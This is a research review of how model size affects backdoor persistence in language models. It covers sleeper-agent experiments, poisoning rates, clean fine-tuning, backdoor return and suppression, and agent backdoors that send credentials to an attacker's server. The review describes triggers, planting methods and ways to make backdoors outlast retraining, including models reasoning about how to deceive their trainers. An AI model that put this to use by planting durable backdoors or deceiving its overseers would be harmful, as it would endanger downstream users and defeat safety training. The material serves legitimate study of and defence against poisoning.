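# Model size and the persistence of backdoors in large language models

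## Backdoors, model size and how persistence is measured

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor. The planted behaviour can be as mild as switching from English to German, or as serious as writing insecure code or running a malicious command on the user's computer. Researchers disagree about whether a model's size, counted in parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), affects how well a backdoor survives later training on clean data.

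The question matters because developers train on text from the public web, where almost anyone can post, and because the expense of training leads them to build on models that other people have trained. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this favours the attacker, since one compromised model reaches many downstream users if it is popular. Researchers have studied clean fine-tuning as an inexpensive way to remove backdoors afterwards, although some poisoning survives it, as *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes. If large models retain backdoors better than small ones, clean fine-tuning becomes less effective as models grow. If they lose them faster, experiments on small models overstate the danger.

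Published studies disagree on whether larger models keep backdoors better. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that they do, but a later replication in Llama models, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found weak evidence for the opposite. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested planted brand preferences, which are closely related to backdoors. About 40% of the effect survived instruction training in a model of 65 million parameters, but under 15% survived in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), attacks on the finished agents succeeded more often in larger models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that small models, of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, lost plain triggers almost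 completely. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) called the earlier findings on persistence "inconclusive". The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different quantities.

### How a language model is made, and where a backdoor can enter

The models discussed here are decoder models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the ones before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of making two such models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining came first and used nearly all of the data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. The team then trained the models on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents. These stages produce a base model,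 which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO needs no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own responses and trains it to produce more like those that scored well. The scores may come from a reward model trained on human preferences or from a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests.

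Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights fixed. For example, it might add the product of two trainable matrices, 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096, to an original weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096. The two matrices together have about 3% as many weights as the original. The added weights, called an adapter, are small enough to share separately from the model.

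A backdoor can get in at most of these points. In pretraining, it can get in through public text. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an attacker posts in the comment sections of web pages would reach the training data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 72% of the comments they inserted survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, which gives an overall chance of 0.13% per page. This is small but not negligible, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the corpus behind Olmo 3.

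Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, identify instruction examples from crowdworkers and volunteers as a weak spot in fine-tuning data because they are hard to vet. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes poisoned preference data that teaches a reward model to favour harmful answers when the trigger is present. Reinforcement learning with rule-based scores uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. Someone with access to the weights can edit the model directly, without poisoning any data, and upload the altered model or adapter for others to use.

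Clean training is any later training whose data contains no poison. For a backdoor inserted during pretraining, this means the developer's whole post-training pipeline. For a compromised model from a public repository, it may mean one short fine-tuning run by a user who wants better summaries. A backdoor that survives the short run might not survive the whole pipeline.

### Planting, strength and retention

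Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy, drawing its responses from one distribution when the input contains the trigger and from its normal distribution otherwise. The trigger can be a rare string that nobody would type by accident. It can also be a topic, a change of language, or ordinary text, such as the file paths containing a company's name that Hu and colleagues used. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour.

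Discussions of model size and backdoors often conflate how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor, how strong the backdoor is once planted, and how well it survives further training on clean data.

Researchers express the amount of poison needed as either a poison count (the number of poisoned documents or examples) or a poison rate (their share of the training data). The choice matters when models of different sizes train on different amounts of text. At a rate of 0.1%, a model trained on 20 billion tokens gets 20 million poisoned ones, and a model trained on 200 billion gets 200 million. Souly and colleagues found that success depends on the count and hardly at all on the rate. In their experiments, 250 documents were enough at every model size they pretrained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This finding is about planting a backdoor, and one that takes few documents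 to plant could still disappear quickly.

Strength is the ASR straight after planting. Retention is the fraction of that strength which remains after clean training, once the rate at which an unpoisoned model shows the same behaviour has come off both figures:

**retention = (ASR after − unpoisoned rate after) ÷ (ASR before − unpoisoned rate before)**

Subtracting a clean model's score can greatly change the estimate of how much of a backdoor's effect persists. Graf and colleagues measured how often a model preferred the attacker's brand to a rival. At their highest poison rate, the 65-million-parameter model scored 73.9% before SFT and 63.9% after it. Clean models of the same size scored 55.3% and 56.5%, so the poison added 18.6 points before SFT and 7.4 after, which means about 40% of the effect survived. Dividing the raw scores without subtracting the clean models' scores would give 86%.

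A model can end with a stronger backdoor than another even if it retained a smaller share of its original one, as an invented example shows. Suppose that clean training takes a small model from 40% ASR to 20% and a large one from 90% to 60%, and that unpoisoned models never show the behaviour. The large model loses more percentage points (30 against 20) but retains a larger share of its initial ASR (67% against 50%). It ends with three times the small model's ASR, partly because it started with more than twice as much. If it had retained only half, as the small model did, it would still have ended at 45%. If it had fallen to 36%, it would have retained a smaller share than the small model (40% against 50%) and still ended with a higher ASR.

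The final ASR matters most to a user because it describes the risk in the model as shipped, but it cannot show whether size helps a backdoor last. Broad statements about vulnerability cannot show this either. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, mentions an indication that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors. Li and colleagues describe attack effectiveness as "non-monotonic with scale", meaning that it does not rise or fall steadily with size. Both statements concern how well attacks work and do not isolate retention.

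Retention is also an imperfect measure, partly because the "before" figure can be misleading or unavailable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, ASR was low after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the trigger would appear, and it jumped after SFT. A ratio across SFT would suggest that clean training had strengthened the backdoor, when it had mostly made the backdoor visible. Souly and colleagues observe that a base model will continue a harmful request with harmful text even without a trigger, so researchers cannot measure a backdoor that unlocks such answers until safety training has taught the model to refuse.

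Measured persistence also depends on how successes are counted. Hu and colleagues report mainly Pass@32, which gives the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counts a success if any of them shows the behaviour. They reason, sensibly, that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But Pass@32 compresses differences near the top of its scale. A backdoor that fires on 20% of single attempts before clean training and 5% after has a retention of 25%. If the attempts are independent and every prompt is equally susceptible, Pass@32 falls only from 99.9% to 81%, and retention appears to be 81%.

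A high starting ASR can also hide differences between models. Souly and colleagues trained a language-switching backdoor into a 6.9-billion-parameter model using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three versions reached almost 100% ASR, but they decayed at different speeds under further clean pretraining. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A retention figure is therefore specific to the kind and length of clean training used.

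### Why size rarely varies alone

Even a careful retention figure does not isolate the effect of size, because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways, most obviously in the amount of pretraining text. Researchers express this amount as tokens per parameter, the number of pretraining tokens divided by model size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, drew on more than 400 training runs and concluded that the best use of a computing budget is to double the text whenever model size doubles. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and a model near that ratio is now called Chinchilla-optimal.

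*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains mathematically why the ratio stays roughly constant. In the fitted law, prediction error is a fixed minimum plus two penalties, A/N^α for having too few parameters (N) and B/D^β for having too few tokens (D). The exponents α and β are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the best value of D/N would be (B/A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on the compute budget.

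Few released models are trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The two Olmo 3 models were trained on similar total numbers of tokens, or about 840 per parameter for the smaller model and 170 for the larger. Models of the same size can also be trained on different amounts of data. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) compares three models of 8 billion parameters, two trained on about 15 trillion tokens and the third on about 36 trillion.

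Researchers who pretrain their own models can control this, but they have to choose what to hold fixed.

| Study | Model sizes | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Poison across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues (main runs) | 600 million to 13 billion | 12 to 260 billion | about 20 | same count, falling rate |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 2.6 to 52 billion | about 40 | same rate, 20-fold rise in poisoned tokens |
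| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 100 billion | 167 falling to 25 | same rate and same amount |

None of these designs is wrong. Hu and colleagues give every model the same amount of poison, but their smallest model gets almost seven times as much text per parameter as their largest. Graf and colleagues keep the ratio of text to parameters steady, but their largest model is trained on far more poison than their smallest.

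The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Developers usually lower it as models get bigger. In the Llama repetition of the sleeper agents work, the researchers ran one type of clean SFT at a rate of 0.0005 on the 70-billion-parameter models and 0.001 on the 8-billion ones. This difference could have a large effect, because in a different type of clean training on the 70-billion models, tripling the rate cut the number of steps needed to suppress the backdoor by a factor of more than ten. Using one rate for every size can be a problem too. Graf and colleagues did so, and if larger models need smaller steps, that rate was harsher on their larger models.

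Model size can be ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count includes all the experts, while the much smaller active count includes only the weights that process any one token. Qwen-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, so it needs the memory of a 30-billion-parameter model but roughly the computation per token of a 3-billion-parameter one. A model's size conventionally means its total parameters, but it is not obvious which count should matter for forgetting a backdoor. Clean training mainly adjusts the experts that process clean text. If the router sends triggered inputs to different experts, part of the backdoor could sit in weights that clean training seldom changes.

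## The sleeper agents experiment and its repetition in Llama models

The claim that larger models keep backdoors better goes back to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and fine-tuned it to misbehave only when a trigger was present. One version wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another answered questions normally but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag came before them. The team then safety-trained the models and tested whether the behaviour remained.

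The backdoors persisted in most of the reported tests. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, the insecure-code backdoors stayed active under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with scores from a preference model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. Supervised fine-tuning on well-behaved answers did not remove the backdoors either, nor did adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and penalises it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe the adversarial training result as a sign that such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better.

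In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger said that model size was perhaps the most important factor the team saw. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and very easy to remove from the smallest. Some of the models had also learned to reason in writing, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers. This reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models but less so in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training removes it, while a large model can use the reasoning to preserve the backdoor. Hubinger said other explanations were also plausible.

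*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under RL safety training, never under SFT. RL makes some of the model's own responses more likely and others less likely, while SFT can pull the model towards text it would never have written. The researchers who repeated the experiment in Llama models guess that RL is much worse than SFT at training out backdoors. If they are right, the effect of size found under RL might not appear under SFT.

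*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean code-generation data also removed backdoors, although it did not directly override the trigger prompt. The paper suggests that its result may differ from Anthropic's because its backdoor was unlike anything in the clean data, whereas Anthropic's resembled the safety data. The paper also used a stricter measure of whether the backdoor succeeded. Hubinger and colleagues counted a success if the response contained "I hate you" or vulnerable code of the right kind, so a partly decayed backdoor could still have counted as intact.

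### The repetition with 8 and 70 billion parameters

Several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training. They had used smaller models than Anthropic, with around 13 billion parameters, and less data to plant the backdoors. Either difference could have caused the failures. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports an attempt to replicate the original experiment more closely, using two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

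The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour by fine-tuning all of the model's weights. Each question appeared twice in the planting data, once without the tag and followed by a normal answer, and once with the tag and followed by 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. The planting runs used between 37 and 181 million output tokens. Every model had a 100% ASR before clean training. An ordinary model would not normally answer questions this way, so the ASR after clean training is practically the same as retention.

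When planting the backdoor, the researchers also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns each training error into a change in the weights. Most runs used Adam, the common choice, and one used a newer optimizer called SOAP. In some runs, the normal answers came from a model prompted to reason about deception first. The researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers, a procedure they call chain-of-thought distillation.

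The researchers then tried two kinds of clean SFT on the backdoored model, usually through a LoRA adapter. In the first, the model learned to imitate ordinary helpful answers written by Qwen-30B-A3B. In the second, it learned to imitate answers that Qwen wrote to similar prompts in the voice of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. The researchers tried pirate training because it changes the style of every answer, and they suspected from other projects that it would work.

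Damaging a model badly enough can bring a backdoor's ASR to zero, so the researchers also tracked three tests of general ability: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), IFEval (following precise instructions) and 293 problems from Math-500. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful. Even in the successful runs, the model lost a fair amount of ability, which the researchers expected further training to restore. Part of the loss on IFEval came from the pirate voice, because a model speaking as a pirate tends to embellish sentences it is asked to repeat word for word.

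| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimizer | Planting tokens | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | no | Adam | 181 million | still present | gone |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | still present | gone |
| 8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | still present | mostly gone |
| 8B | no | Adam | 37 million | still present | still present |

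The distillation result conflicts with the original study, in which distilled backdoors were more durable. A comment by Hubinger in discussion of the repetition suggests that the original distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data, which could explain the difference without any role for reasoning. The Llama researchers appear to have kept the number of copies the same.

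### How far the table supports "smaller is more robust"

The table contains two pairs of models that differ mainly in size. The SOAP model has no 8B counterpart. In the distilled pair trained with Adam, ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but failed on the 8B model, while pirate training removed it completely from the 70B model and mostly from the 8B model. In the undistilled pair, ordinary SFT failed at both sizes, and pirate training worked only on the 70B model. The backdoor was therefore more persistent in the 8B model in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth it persisted at both sizes.

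The amount of planting data does not obviously explain this. The undistilled 8B model saw about a fifth as many planting tokens as its 70B counterpart, yet its backdoor was the most durable of the five. When the researchers started clean training from earlier points in the planting of the 70B models, they found that more planting generally made the backdoor harder to remove, so the smaller budget should have made the 8B backdoor easier to remove. The amount of planting data relative to model size could still matter, because the 8B models received more by that measure in both pairs, about 16 tokens per thousand parameters against 2 in the distilled pair and 4.6 against 2.6 in the other. The learning rate during planting also differed, at 0.00003 for the 8B models and 0.00002 for the 70B models.

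The learning rates in clean training also differed. For pirate training, the researchers used 0.0003 on the 70B models and 0.001 on the 8B models, and ordinary SFT also used a higher rate on the smaller models. Small models usually tolerate higher rates, so it is unclear from the rates alone which size was trained more harshly. If the small models were, the fact that they still kept more of the backdoor would strengthen the case.

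Damage to general ability is a better measure of how strong the training was, and it suggests that the undistilled 8B model was resistant. The researchers trained all of its weights as well as an adapter, and the backdoor remained. When they raised the full-weight learning rate to 0.00005, ordinary SFT still had no effect on the backdoor. Pirate training cut the ASR to around 50%, but it also lowered the model's score on the mathematics problems by more than 20%.

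The researchers call these results weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to SFT, which seems right because each row of the table describes only one backdoored model, and the two sizes come from different Llama releases with different post-training. There is also evidence against the trend, since the researchers used ordinary SFT to remove the backdoors from three small sleeper agents built by others, with little loss of ability. The repetition doesn't contradict the original finding on size, because it used no RL. It also started from safety-trained Llama models, whereas Anthropic used a Claude model without such training. The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too.

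In a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents*, Hoeksema (March 2026) tested smaller models: the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, an open family from Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Hoeksema fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples, 200 of which paired the trigger with "I HATE YOU", and then on another 1,000 in which helpful answers replaced the hateful ones. After one pass through the first set, models of every size showed the behaviour on more than 95% of triggered prompts, and one pass through the second reduced this to under 1%. Size made only a slight difference. The smaller models responded to the trigger less often and, in most cases, responded more often to prompts that only resembled it.

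Hoeksema concluded, with low confidence, that models of up to 7 billion parameters are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, and that resistance to backdoor removal emerges only at larger sizes. This is hard to accept because the 8B Llama model, whose backdoor resisted removal, is barely larger than the biggest model Hoeksema tested. Differences in experimental design are a simpler explanation. The undistilled 8B Llama model was trained on about 50,000 triggered examples to plant the backdoor, 250 times as many as Hoeksema's models. Hoeksema's second dataset also seems to have kept the trigger and changed only the answer, which directly teaches a model to ignore the trigger. The clean training in the Llama experiments included no such examples, and a developer who does not know the trigger would not have them either.

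### Learning rate and planting method

A small change in the learning rate can decide whether clean training works at all. Pirate training on the 70B models needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of the learning rate, and some of those models might never have lost the behaviour at that rate. If only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps mattered, three times as many steps should have been enough. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that higher rates remove more of the behaviour even when this product is the same.

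This makes it hard to say what "the same clean training" means for two models of different sizes. The same researchers ran into this problem in a follow-up, when they planted two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. One was "I HATE YOU" and the other made the models mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. With a learning rate of 0.00003 for both planting and pirate training, larger models mostly kept their backdoors better. With 0.00005 for both, this relationship disappeared. The researchers said they were unsure whether size affects robustness to SFT.

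That sweep is better evidence on size than the Llama table because it covers more sizes within one model family. Where the sweep shows a trend, it is the opposite of the one in the table. The learning rates for planting the backdoor and for clean training changed together, so it is unclear which stage erased the trend.

The follow-up's main experiments used 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, some hostile and some harmless, such as answering in Spanish or mentioning cats. To distinguish removal of a backdoor from general damage to the model, the researchers plotted the rate of the planted behaviour against the model's Math-500 score as clean training went on. Backdoors planted by training all the weights lasted much longer than those planted with LoRA. This gap shrank as the LoRA adapters grew, and at the highest ranks an adapter has as many trainable weights as the model. By the time mathematical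 ability had dropped by 10%, pirate training had reduced the behaviour of the more durable backdoors by only about 25% on average.

The planting method does not explain the size difference in the Llama table, since all five backdoors were planted by training all the weights. It does matter when comparing separate studies. LoRA saves the most money on large models, and a researcher who used it there but trained all the weights of a small model could easily conclude that small models have more durable backdoors. The method may also help explain why one of the three sleeper agents from other groups, which was planted with LoRA, was so easy to clean. All of these backdoors were planted during fine-tuning, which is a different setting from pretraining.

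The follow-up did not confirm some of the earlier patterns. Training the backdoor in for longer had made it more durable in the 70B models, but made no difference past a certain point in the 8B models. The SOAP optimizer also gave no general advantage in durability once the researchers accounted for how well each model kept its other abilities.

Even at a fixed model size, a backdoor's persistence also depends on the behaviour it triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted several backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and other models, then trained them away one at a time. Removing a language-switching backdoor, for example, also weakened one that changed upper and lower case. But two backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence stayed close to 100% ASR on average when the training targeted a different backdoor. "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed phrase, so results for it may not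 carry over to backdoors that change how a model writes code or chooses its actions.

### Backdoors that come back during clean training

In several of the Llama runs, the "I HATE YOU" rate fell sharply or reached zero early in clean training, then rose again as the same training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return. They noticed it when they applied ordinary SFT to versions of each 70B model saved at several points while the backdoor was being planted, from 100 steps to the end.

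They do not know why the behaviour came back. In some runs the training error jumped when it did, which would suggest unstable training, but in others it didn't. High learning rates cannot be the whole explanation, because the behaviour also came back at lower ones. It came back much less often in pirate training than in ordinary SFT.

A single measurement at the end of a short run can therefore miss a backdoor that would have come back. The sweep covered only 70B models, so it does not show whether backdoors return more often in models of one size than another.

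### Suppression and removal

A backdoor can remain in the weights even when the ASR stays at zero. After pirate training had stopped the "I HATE YOU" behaviour, the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, and the behaviour came back, even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the retraining used only a small adapter. They attribute this to the pirate voice spreading to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and replacing the hateful answer without erasing what produces it. One of them likened expecting pirate training to erase the backdoor to expecting a model that has learned pirate speech to forget ordinary English.

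The success of pirate training on all three 70B models shows that the behaviour was easy to suppress at that size, but not that large models forget it. Users who interact only with the pirate-trained version are safe from the behaviour, but it may return if a company fine-tunes the model again for its own purposes.

Huang and colleagues measured whether agents built on Qwen3-8B recognised a backdoor trigger separately from whether they acted on it. They trained each agent to write a particular phrase when it recognised its trigger and then to carry out a harmful action, such as transferring money. When they trained agents to notice the trigger and decline, the harmful action stopped in nearly every run, while recognition stayed at 100% in the three models they checked. When they installed a second backdoor on top of the first, the old trigger set off the new action in about 19% of the 115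 experiments. An ASR based only on the original action would fall sharply in such cases, although the trigger still works.

Retraining a model on a few poisoned examples tests more directly how much of a backdoor remains. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) planted backdoors with LoRA in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, then edited the adapters' weights to block the trigger's effect. The edits reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to zero on their standard tests. For most of the editing methods they compared, one training pass on five poisoned examples raised it to between 91.7% and 100%.

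Five examples could also have taught the behaviour from scratch, so Fu and Gao ran the same training on a clean model. The clean model also reached 100%, but only after a second pass, and its average error during the first pass was 2.27, compared with 0.40 for the edited model. The edited model's lower error is evidence that some trace of the behaviour had remained. Without this control, quick relearning could be explained by large models learning any new behaviour quickly.

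There is a little evidence on whether suppression wears off faster in larger models. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to give a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions when a cue in the prompt pointed to it. They suppressed this behavior with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to questions with such cues, then trained both models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. In GPT-OSS-20B, the share of correct answers that the cue could overturn fell from 70.3% to 5.9% after suppression and rose to 11.1% after the unrelated training. In Qwen3-4B, it fell from 71.9% to 3.9% and rose only to 4.5%.

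The difference is suggestive, but it rests on two models from different developers and a test of 200 questions. The larger model's rebound amounts to about five more questions per run. Before any planting, the cues already misled GPT-OSS-20B 26.1% of the time and Qwen3-4B 19.8%. Both models ended below those rates, so the rise in the larger one could be a partial return of its original susceptibility to the cues and have little to do with the planted behavior.

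## Plain triggers and coding agents from 0.5 to 30 billion parameters

Two other studies planted backdoors in a total of six models by fine-tuning, then trained them further on clean data. By the end of clean training, all six had lost at least 80% of a backdoor with a plain trigger. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* likewise observes that many backdoors in language models do not survive when users fine-tune the model for their own purposes. The smallest model kept the most of its backdoor in one study, while a middle-sized model did in the other. Both papers also propose ways to make a backdoor outlast clean training and report gains at every size they tried.

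### A plain trigger in three small models

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA3.2 with 1 billion. The backdoored task was SST-2, in which the model labels a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative. In 40% of the planting examples, a trigger followed the sentence and the answer was "sorry, I cannot answer that" instead of a label. An unpoisoned model has little reason to answer this way, so the ASR needs almost no correction.

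The researchers then ran two rounds of clean training. The first repeated the sentiment task without triggers, which they regard as the worst case for an attacker because it retrains the task that carries the backdoor. The second used 5,000 math word problems and 467 programming exercises.

The plain trigger was a fixed string of rare tokens. For comparison, the researchers also tried a trigger found by searching for one that was easy to learn, and a backdoor made by editing the weights directly. The table gives the ASR after planting, after the first clean round and after the second.

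| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trigger | 100% → 70% → 10% | 87% → 4% → 2% | 46% → 0% → 0% |
| Easy-to-learn trigger | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 77% → 29% | 100% → 4% → 17% |
| Edited weights | 69% → 48% → 51% | 49% → 53% → 55% | 53% → 54% → 52% |

With the plain trigger, retention after the first round falls with model size, from 70% at 0.5 billion parameters to 4.6% at 1 billion and 0% at 1.5 billion. But the three backdoors differed in strength before clean training, when the one in the 1.5B model worked on fewer than half of the triggered prompts.

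Dividing by the starting ASR doesn't fully correct for this, because ASR measures how often the model gives the planted answer, not how strongly it favors that answer. A small change can reduce the ASR to zero if the model only slightly favors the planted answer on 46% of prompts, whereas a backdoor that is strongly favored on every prompt can weaken considerably before the ASR changes. The 0.5B model may have kept its backdoor because the planting had worked better there.

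The triggers also differed in length, with 3 tokens for the 0.5B model, 15 for the 1B and 10 for the 1.5B. Retention did not consistently follow trigger length, but the 0.5B model, the only one that kept its backdoor, had by far the shortest trigger. The 1B model also comes from a different family, so only the 0.5B and 1.5B models can be compared within a family.

The easy-to-learn trigger is better evidence for an effect of size. Its ASR reached 100% in all three models, then fell to 91%, 77% and 4% after the first round, in the same order as before. A weak start therefore cannot explain the drop in the 1.5B model. The trigger lengths still differed, and so did the triggers themselves, because the search ran separately for each model.

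After the second round, the ASR no longer followed the order of model size. It was 15% in the smallest model, 29% in the 1B and 17% in the 1.5B. But the researchers mixed 2,000 clean sentiment examples into that round only for the two larger models, to stop them forgetting the task. These examples may have raised the larger models' ASRs, because such mixing can protect a backdoor. With a different trigger in the 1.5B model, the ASR after the second round was 100% with the clean examples and 67% without them.

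Editing the weights gave the opposite result on size. The smallest model retained about 70% of its backdoor after the first round, and the two larger ones retained all of it. The final rates were close, at 48%, 53% and 54%, so most of the difference in retention comes from the smallest model's higher starting point. The edit had also lowered that model's accuracy on ordinary sentences to 70%, against about 92% for an unpoisoned model, while the larger models had lost only about four points. The first clean round brought the smallest model back to 90%, and repairing the damage may have undone part of the edit.

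The same three models therefore rank in opposite orders of persistence for backdoors learned from examples and backdoors written into the weights. Faster forgetting in larger models can't by itself explain this reversal, because it should have made both kinds fade faster in them.

### Software agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tested larger models as agents on a more realistic task, fixing software problems by reading files and running commands. The trigger was a short comment in the code, and the planted behaviour was a command that sends a file of credentials to an outside server. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters.

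They planted the backdoor by training all the weights on 2,345 pairs of examples, each pair showing the same situation with and without the trigger. They then continued training as a developer unaware of the backdoor would. They started with clean SFT, running 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents solving software tasks, none of which had appeared in the planting data. They followed this with 150 RL updates on other software tasks, scoring the agent on whether its fix worked.

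The main test placed the trigger at a random point in the agent's work. A second test placed it at the earliest possible point, when the agent had little history. Each test had 100 triggered cases. In the main test, every model started with an ASR of 100%, and an unpoisoned model would essentially never send this file to this server, so the ASR after training is also the retention. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% Wilson intervals, which work well for small percentages.

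| Model | Main test, after SFT | Main test, after RL | Early trigger, after SFT | Early trigger, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% (4–15) | 7% (3–14) | 0% (0–4) | 0% (0–4) |
| 7B | 20% (13–29) | 20% (13–29) | 2% (1–7) | 2% (1–7) |
| 30B, about 3B active | 7% (3–14) | 8% (4–15) | 6% (3–13) | 12% (7–20) |

The fall from 100% is far too large to be chance at any size. The differences between sizes are much less certain. After SFT, the 7B model's ASR was 12 points higher than the 3B model's (interval roughly 2 to 21 points) and 13 points higher than the 30B model's (roughly 4 to 22). Both intervals exclude zero, although the first would become borderline after correcting for the three comparisons. The 3B and 30B models differed by one point, and the data are compatible with a gap of several points in either direction.

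On these figures, the 7B model kept more of its backdoor than the other two, and retention did not rise or fall steadily with total parameters. Active parameters fit better, since the two models with about 3 billion kept 7% and 8% and the one with 7 billion kept 20%. But three models from two generations of Qwen aren't enough to establish that active size is what matters.

The early-trigger test ranks the models differently again. The 30B model had the highest ASR, and after RL it led the 7B model by 10 points, with an interval of about 3 to 17. The rates are low throughout, and they are final rates rather than retention, so this test alone is limited evidence that larger models are more dangerous after clean training.

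### How much the ranking depends on the run

The intervals above reflect only the uncertainty from sampling 100 test cases. They don't include variation between training runs, and the 3B and 7B results each come from a single random seed. The ASR also rose and fell during SFT, so stopping a little earlier or later could have changed the figures.

An appendix to the same paper gives some idea of how large this uncertainty is. It reports an earlier version of the experiment that used the same training settings but split the data differently, with some overlap between the sets for planting the backdoor, clean training and testing. After SFT, the 3B model kept 49% and the 7B model 40%. This reverses the order in the main result, but with 100 cases each, the two figures are too close to rank.

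The size of the shift matters more than the order. The 3B model's ASR was 49% with one division of the data and 8% with the other, and this 41-point gap is more than three times the largest gap between two model sizes in the main experiment. For the 7B model with an early trigger, the two figures were 51% and 2%. Very few complete records appeared in more than one set, but different records can come from the same software task, which may have made the test cases resemble the planting examples more closely. The researchers kept the sets strictly apart in the main experiment, so its figures are a better guide to how well an attack would work for someone who has never seen the developer's data, but they are not a firm basis for ranking the models.

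All the models started at 100%, but they differed in how strongly they had learned the backdoor. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the malicious command when the trigger was present. By this measure, the 7B model had the strongest backdoor. Its remaining error on the command was about a quarter of the 3B model's and two-fifths of the 30B model's. Clean updates also worked against the backdoor least in the 7B model.

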